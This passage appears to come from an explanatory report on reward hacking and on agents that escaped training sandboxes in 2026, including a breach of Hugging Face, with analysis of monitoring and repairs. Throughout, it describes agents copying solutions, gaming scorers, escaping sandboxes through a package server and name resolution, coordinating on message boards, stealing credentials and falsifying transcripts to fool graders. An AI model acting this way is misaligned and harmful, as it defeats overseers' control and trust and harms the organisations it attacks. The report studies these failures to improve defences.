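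Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect. It recommends manually inspecting high-scoring kernels even when they pass every automatic check.

### Answers within an agent's reach

A coding agent has a shell and often a network connection, so it may be able to find a finished solution instead of writing one. Poolside, which develops coding models, encountered this during model training. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects, rose by about 20% over a weekend, to roughly 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. No other benchmark showed a similar jump.

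Each task restored a project to its state before a particular repair, but the container still held the project's later history, including the repair. Agents searched that history and found the answer. Roesner and Kohno found a leak of the same kind in the containers for two self-modifying systems. Someone had reported that leak the year before, and Adams and colleagues found versions of it in three other benchmarks.

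Poolside removed the later history, but a review of further runs showed agents searching GitHub for the solutions. Blocking GitHub helped on the affected benchmarks but was awkward because installing the agent and the scorer also required access to the site. Agents then tried web archives and package registries, sometimes without success. An explicit instruction not to copy solutions reduced the behavior in early tests but didn't end it.

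Adams and colleagues conclude that benchmark design alone can't solve the problem while agents have network access. This holds for benchmarks that test web research or need online material. A program search is usually easier to protect, because its operator can install packages beforehand, run the scorer elsewhere and give the candidate no network connection. Even then, it would sometimes be unclear whether an agent had cheated. In one graphics task, an agent found a related program on its author's website and used it as inspiration, as programmers often do.

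OpenAI describes a more serious breach, also in model training, in its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents reached outside networks. In an earlier training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether the outputs matched. A flaw in the set-up also let it write files into the environment where the copy was stored, which gave it access to the program itself. The agent copied the program into its submission and received the reward, which reinforced the behavior.

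Held-out tests couldn't have exposed this submission, because an exact copy of the reference program gives the right output for every input. The sandbox failed to isolate the reference from the agent. A safer design would keep the reference on a separate machine that accepts only inputs, as plain data, and has no folder the agent can write to. As a second check, the scorer could compare the text of each submission with the text of the reference.

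Another agent had to set a post on a local test site to a particular time, but its tools had no function for that. It found that its browser ran with administrator privileges and used them to change the post's time. OpenAI writes that the model received a reward in cases like this one too. The operator should have removed the privileges and checked beforehand that the task was possible without them.

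When OpenAI later reviewed the models' recorded reasoning, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. Most of the cheating used answers from public websites or version histories. Models also tried to erase or alter the record of how they got an answer. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use, which supports the practice of having the host write the evidence.

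Deleting the copied library wouldn't undo what the model learned from the reward for it. The operator would have to restore a version of the model saved before that reward.

The GSO benchmark asks agents to speed up real software. Its developers had GPT-5 review each attempt several times independently and took the majority verdict. On average, GPT-5 classed 30% of attempts as reward hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. The benchmark counts an attempt as a success only if it achieves at least 95% of an expert's speedup, and at that threshold the rate fell to between 1% and 5%.

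One change by OpenAI's o3 made Python load a different copy of the library from the one the agent was meant to improve, so the scorer timed the wrong copy. A scorer can prevent this by starting from a clean environment and confirming which files it has loaded. A change by Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke no boundary but made the code incorrect. The original code checked whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, and the new version looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. It would accept the list 10, 13, 12, 11, 14 and return the rows in the wrong order, but the tests contained no such list.

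GSO's percentages are rates for one benchmark, as judged by one reviewer. The developers checked hundreds of the flagged hacks by hand, which helps establish how often the reviewer's flags are correct, but not how many hacks the reviewer missed.

### Why the cases give no general rate

A single confirmed case proves that a fault is possible, and its cause is often clear. When the GenProg researchers changed the scoring or prohibited the behavior, they eventually got programs that worked. An operator who uses a similar scorer has good reason to make the same fix without waiting for statistics. But to know how common such faults are, one would need to know how many runs had no fault and how many had a fault that nobody noticed.

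| Case | Kind of work | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Program search, self-modifying | One heuristic's worth neared the maximum |
| GenProg's deleted files | Program search | Broken programs had perfect scores |
| AI Scientist | Research agent | Runaway processes, storage use and edited code |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Program search | Readers ran the published kernels |
| Nvidia's kernel agents | Program search | Planned checks after the search |
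| Laguna M.1 | Model training | A sudden jump on a single benchmark |
| OpenAI's reference program | Model training | A review after a later incident |
| GSO | Agent evaluation | A language-model reviewer |

Most of these discoveries depended on an obvious anomaly or on someone who decided to look. A fault that raised a speedup from 1.5 to 1.7 times would have attracted little attention at Sakana. Poolside noticed its leak because the score jumped. If the model had used the version history from the start of training, its score would have been too high all along, and there would have been no jump to investigate. OpenAI found the copied reference program only because an incident had prompted it to search old training records. Outsiders could correct Sakana because it had published its kernels, but they cannot check the results of a company that publishes only its scores.

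The known cases overrepresent large exploits and organizations that disclose their exploits. A count of published cases also can't show whether exploits are becoming more common, since more people now run program search systems and more of them check the results.

An operator can estimate the exploit rate for a particular search by auditing a random sample of all its candidates, including those that failed. If a thorough audit of 300 programs finds no exploit, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would give only a 5% chance of finding none. The highest-scoring programs need a separate audit, since a successful exploit is much more likely to be among them.

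## Incident reports of AI agents that reached outside networks

Between May and July 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI was training and testing repeatedly reached the internet from sandboxes with no direct connection to it. In July, hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. These agents weren't self-modifying program search systems, but they too ran generated code in sandboxes to earn a score. They got out through a shared package service, and a program search system's sandbox may have one too.

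### A package server with its own connection

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with a shell, Python and other tools. The containers got packages from Artifactory, a JFrog server that OpenAI hosted inside its research network. The server could download from the internet, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. It therefore gave the containers an indirect path to the internet and let supposedly separate runs leave files for each other.

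In its technical report, OpenAI traces the misuse of this server to training tasks that agents couldn't complete. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents that it couldn't open. It tried to make the package server fetch them, failed, and left a stray file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents didn't need to exploit a security flaw to post notes, because the shared credential let them write files.

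By May 26, partly with the help of tips on the message board, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the server. A month later, agents gained administrator rights on the server, and on July 4 their heavy traffic made it fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and blocked the routes it knew agents had exploited. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

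The rebuilt server still served many runs and had internet access, and on July 8 agents used it to reach the internet again. They also built a new message board out of folder names, which required only the permissions needed to install a package. The next day, two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes and gained administrator rights on the virtual machines around them. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound filter blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package server.

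### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber activity.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public data set and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 production servers and copy four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

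At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, and outside investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's incident responders didn't end the intrusion, and OpenAI connected its own agents with it only on July 20.

### What the agents were after

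METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly all from July 7 to 13.

Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 communicated on the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the agents active on the board when the attack began took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined. This channel between runs mattered as much as the route to the internet because it let hundreds of agents use what one had discovered.

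METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags from public information. But the ExploitGym paper describes a second check for whether an agent had used the intended flaw. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they expected a language model to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained another way. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify their transcripts and interfere with the grading. They searched Hugging Face for other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked.

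OpenAI's version of the scorer had no second check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the computed flag. The attack therefore couldn't have improved the agent's score. A secret seed for generating the flags would have stopped agents from computing them, but agents with impossible tasks would still have had a reason to look for another shortcut.

OpenAI's accounts of the motive differ. Its first disclosure, on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026), described agents intent on stealing test solutions, and its technical report also says that they looked for solutions online. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a summary published the same day as the technical report, agrees with METR that most of the agents already had the flag. METR's conclusion has better support than the July statement, which OpenAI issued a day after making the connection. If METR is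 right, better protection of the answers wouldn't have removed the main motive.

The attempts to falsify transcripts partly succeeded. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI said that no attempt it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors use, but its review included earlier training, so the two findings may concern different records. METR's finding still shows a weakness in logs that the host writes, because these agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that runs commands, which made the host record false results. A reliable log has to come from a component that agents cannot reach even after the sandbox fails.

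METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information, although METR states that any important redactions are marked. The investigators also delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. They caught several errors and expect that others remain. The figure of 1,200 is relatively reliable because it comes largely from a text search for use of the message board, while the figure of 700 and the findings about motives depend more on the model's reading of long transcripts.

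### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before July 20.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response didn't learn of the board's significance |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym, but advised that the run need not stop |
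| July 5 | An alert after the package server failed, then signs of an administrator-level break-in | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations two days later |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of the package server's cloud identity | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

The June 27 alert is the most revealing because the responders identified the evaluation and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into the wider network. But the on-call staff didn't treat this as a reason to stop the run. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not know that the board existed or what the communication meant. They responded to a break-in on one server. The rebuild cleared the board, but nobody had dealt with the reason for it.

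The July 19 delay in responding to the alert also gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and to take control of a host machine. Responders began stopping the runs only after that.

OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's recorded reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

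Thirty hours would have been enough time to stop the agents, but the replay was an easy test because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior. The result doesn't show how well the monitors would detect a different escape. The replay also measured only the alert, not whether staff would act on it. On June 27, staff had an alert, correctly traced its source and let the run continue.

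### Competing explanations

One explanation is faulty sandbox engineering. OpenAI points out that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which no operator could have patched. But OpenAI could have expected some flaw in a large server that wasn't designed to contain hostile programs, and it left the server's connection in place after the first escape. The original message board is stronger evidence of a design fault because it required no software flaw.

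Another explanation is that the tasks and the training encouraged the agents to look for a way out. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

Some of that difference may come from how long the agents worked. Agents stop when they solve their task, so those that can't solve it have more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to use the board. Limiting the agents' effort might therefore have helped even if the impossible tasks had stayed in the benchmark.

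Unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, either. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the intended flaw, which is more than the 198 without a correct answer. The estimate may be too high, or models may have obtained some of the flags by other routes, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

Training had also rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions, as with the copied reference program. OpenAI found that attempts to probe surrounding systems increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. In preliminary results from a later experiment, OpenAI reported that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. If the reduction applied equally to the July agents, about seven of the 700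 would still have attacked, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials.

The remaining explanation is slow incident response. OpenAI partly accepts this, conceding that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. Fifty-five days passed between the first confirmed internet access through the package server and the containment measures of July 20. But stopping the June run wouldn't have been enough if OpenAI had later restarted its tests on the same design, because the agents that escaped in July exploited a different flaw.

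All three explanations have good evidence, and they can all be true. The design of the sandbox seems the most important because changing it would have kept the agents from reaching outside networks, regardless of their aims or the staff's speed. A prefilled package server without an internet connection couldn't have relayed their traffic to the internet. Better tasks would have led fewer agents to try to get out, and a faster response would have limited the damage.

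OpenAI's report attributes the agents' behavior to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The combination may have been unexpected, but "rare" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents had used the message board and reached the internet in training runs more than a month before the July evaluation.

### The announced repairs

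OpenAI took its first measures on July 20. It blocked ExploitGym, required microVMs for all workloads in the research sandbox system and initially cut off all their outbound connections. It later removed the package server from that system. In August it announced a permanent redesign whose main parts correspond closely to the failures.

| What failed | Announced repair | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
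| Agents broke out of containers | Sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk code | Flaws in the software that runs the virtual machines |
| An agent got around the outbound filter through a permitted server | Two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | A service that both layers permit |
| Agents with stolen cloud credentials created new connections between the research network and the internet | Network boundaries that workloads and compromised services can't change | Administrator accounts that can still change them |
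| The package server relayed requests and messages | Supporting services that OpenAI has isolated, restricted or replaced | A service that nobody has recognized as a relay |
| Agents moved around inside OpenAI's systems for days | More sensors on host machines, and tripwires | Routes without a sensor or tripwire |
| Staff left one run going and took hours to stop another | Tools that halt evaluations by workload, agent or task | A stop command that fails, or that nobody gives |

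Virtual machines alone wouldn't have prevented the July escape. On July 9, the agents had taken control inside a virtual machine, but they got out through the network. A stronger sandbox would have helped more on July 19, when agents used a kernel flaw to get from a container to its host.

The two network layers protect against a mistake in either one. But if both had allowed connections to the package server, the agents could still have used it as they did.

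A tripwire is a decoy, such as a credential that no legitimate job needs. Any use of it is suspicious, so it should cause few false alarms. A tripwire alert would have been harder to dismiss than a network scan, which is normal agent behavior in a cybersecurity evaluation.

OpenAI also changed the rule for ambiguous alerts. Responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, the responders on June 27 would have needed evidence that the run was safe before letting it continue. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdowns and on training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping.

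### The September incident

On September 20, less than a month after OpenAI announced the redesign, an agent in training reached the internet through name resolution. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The agent's search tool returned nothing useful, and its attempts to contact search engines directly failed. It then found that the sandbox's resolver forwarded queries outside the sandbox, and used those queries to question a public chatbot.

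*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an OpenAI staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

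This escape was far less serious than the one in July. The accounts describe a single agent and no break-in at another company. But as in July, the agent had a task it couldn't complete with its tools and found a permitted service that forwarded its requests. This time the monitoring worked, which supports OpenAI's decision to extend it to training and evaluation runs. The failed stop shows that operators have to test the whole sequence from the alert to the end of the last process.

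The incident also raises doubts about how far the redesign had progressed. Either the network layers OpenAI had announced in August didn't cover name resolution, or they weren't yet in place for this run. OpenAI had said at the time that some workloads were still waiting for upgrades. After the September incident, it blocked the route in two independent layers and restricted name queries to approved domains and record types. It also paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the one involved.

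Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured tests. Such mistakes are more like the September incident than the flaws that agents exploited in July, and they are easier to catch. Testing forbidden connections, including name queries, before each run would probably find an open route, but it would have missed the package server's unknown flaws. METR notes that agents at other companies have also improvised message boards, so communication between runs isn't limited to OpenAI's models or its package server.

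### Developments since October

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it now trains its frontier models, and runs most of its evaluations, without access to the live internet. The August plan had allowed some research workloads to fetch live pages case by case. Agents now practice searching and browsing on a stored collection of web content. They keep their browsers and coding tools but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorized. The environment keeps some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor the experiments.

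This uses the same solution as a prefilled package server, but for the web. Its drawback is that agents can't practice on current pages or on sites that respond to their actions, except where OpenAI has built a copy.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also reports a large test of the new defenses, in which teams of agents running OpenAI's most capable models for cybersecurity attacked isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents, which had access to code and configuration details, escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a compression library that other companies' software also uses, according to Diario TI.

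The test agents got past the same kinds of boundary that had failed in July. Their success shows that virtual machines and network filters still had exploitable flaws after months of work. It doesn't show how likely an escape is in normal training, because the agents had inside information that an ordinary agent wouldn't start with. OpenAI could repair the flaws it found, but others may remain.

Another case became public in November. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that an internal model tried to reach the internet with its own network code after the sandbox's proxy failed. The May and September attempts also followed the failure of a tool the agent was supposed to use. An operator can reduce such attempts by ending a run when a required service goes down, instead of letting the agent look for a substitute. Later that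 month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxing as one layer of protection, alongside alignment training, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

There is still little independent evidence about the repairs. METR's investigation excluded the safeguards and the planned fixes. OpenAI itself ran the replay of the July activity and the October test attacks, and Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the corrections. A fuller check would give outsiders a working copy of the environment and let them choose the attacks. They would try to contact an external server and pass a message between two isolated runs. They would also trigger an alert without warning the staff on duty and measure how long it took to stop every process in the run.
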